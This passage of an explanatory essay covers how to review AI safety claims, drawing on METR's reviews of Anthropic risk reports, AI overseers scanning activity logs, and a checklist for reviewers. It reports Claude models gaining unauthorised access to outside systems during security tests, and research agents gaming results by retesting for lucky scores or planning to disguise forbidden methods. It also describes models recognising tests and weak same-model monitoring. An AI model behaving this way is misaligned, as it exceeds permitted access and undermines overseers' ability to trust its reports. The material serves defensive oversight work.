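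The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs with an unusually clear preference. Researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering, and 68% of the time on confident judgements made after discussion. The disagreement supports the premise that alignment research involves judgements people find difficult, but it does not prove that they are all wrong in the same direction.

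Models do better when an experiment can show which choice was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to design experiments and interpret the results for eight machine-learning problems, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

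Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear feedback, so their models could learn from each experiment. The models in TASTE had to judge proposals that nobody had carried out. TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. A low score could mean that the model, the experts, or both have poor judgement. SoundnessBench, which tested models on other research proposals, also relied on experts' opinions. Until someone carries out enough of the proposals, reviewers should not let either an AI system or a single expert decide which safety research is worth doing.

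### An outside review of a company's safety case

Companies already ask outsiders to judge some of their safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) in which the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Developers would use automated alignment research to support this kind of assessment, though the report itself is not an AI-written research paper.

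In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

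A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot do enough damage, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable successor. A reviewer should therefore report on the conclusion and each argument for it separately, and say what changes to the system would require a new review.

METR could also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Companies may have good reasons to withhold examples, such as security, but someone outside the company needs to read them and explain whether they affect the conclusion.

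METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR was in much the same position as a journal reviewer who has the full manuscript but not the data. Anthropic also had the right to block the review or redact parts of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusion.

METR later got much more access to examine a different risk, that AI systems might greatly speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR could disclose whether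 Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

METR (2026) had also separated the conclusion from the evidence in a May review of Anthropic's previous report on the same risk. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Reviewers of ordinary papers can likewise believe a claim because of other studies and still tell the editor that the paper does not support it.

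The August report also shows how several arguments can depend on one assumption. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and used an alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely. If a model can recognize a test, it might hide what it can do and also behave better than usual, which would weaken both arguments. Anthropic listed this as a limitation. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already warned that this ability weakens tests, and had noted misaligned behaviour that the company's alignment assessment missed.

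### What AI overseers can and cannot add

AI overseers can examine far more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

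Anthropic found three of the cases after scanning about 141,000 records of Claude's activity. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, but the search missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth case, while gathering records to share with METR. Checking the original records more thoroughly would not have revealed the fourth case, so reviewers need to ask how the records were chosen as well as how the overseer read them.

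Anthropic then broadened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these, which people could not have done in a reasonable time. The search found the same four cases again, and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but four cases make a small test. If the process caught only half of such cases, it would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. The known cases also came from tests built by the same outside company, so other incidents might look different. Anthropic could learn more by planting varied examples in the records and counting how many the process finds.

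An overseer may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods, approved the code and later reviewed suspected cheating. The overseers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a result. The true rate may be higher, because the 2.4% includes only cheating that the overseers caught. If an agent did something that Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly considers acceptable, an overseer running on the same model would probably accept it.

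In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent retested the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, it copied a benchmark's format or planned to disguise a forbidden method. Some agents stated these plans in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch. Reasoning logs are less reliable when a model has learned to leave such plans out, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

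An overseer from another company may have different weaknesses, but it has probably learned from much of the same text and from similar human ratings. People in the same field also share assumptions. A developer will therefore get more independent checks by varying the evidence and methods as well as the reviewers. For example, one team could test a model's behaviour while another examines its internal workings, provided the two tests would not fail for the same reason.

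Anthropic's *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review can be useful if it finds a contradiction or a missing argument that people can verify. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned model might also approve an assessment that concluded it was safe.

### How to review a safety claim

1. Write down what the researchers measured and what they want readers to believe about real use. "The method reduced deception on two benchmarks" and "the model will be honest with customers" need different evidence. If the paper does not explain how it gets from one to the other, ask the authors to explain or to make the smaller claim.

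2. Ask what result a dangerous system would have produced. If a scheming model would pass the test as easily as a safe one, a pass does not help to tell them apart. A test that the model can recognise may have this problem even if the scoring is perfect.

3. Group the evidence by what it depends on, such as one theory, model, benchmark or AI judge. Estimate the chance that each group is wrong as a whole, and ask for a direct test of the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false. Any such estimate is rough, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the chance is zero.

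4. Test the review process with planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team ask an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. The planted errors should include correct experiments with mistaken conclusions about safety, because a reviewer who only checks code and calculations would miss those.

5. State what the reviewers could examine, what the developer withheld, and who could change or block the review. If a conclusion depends on material that readers cannot see, tell them so. Also state which version of the system the conclusion covers, since developers may want to cite the review when they release the next one.
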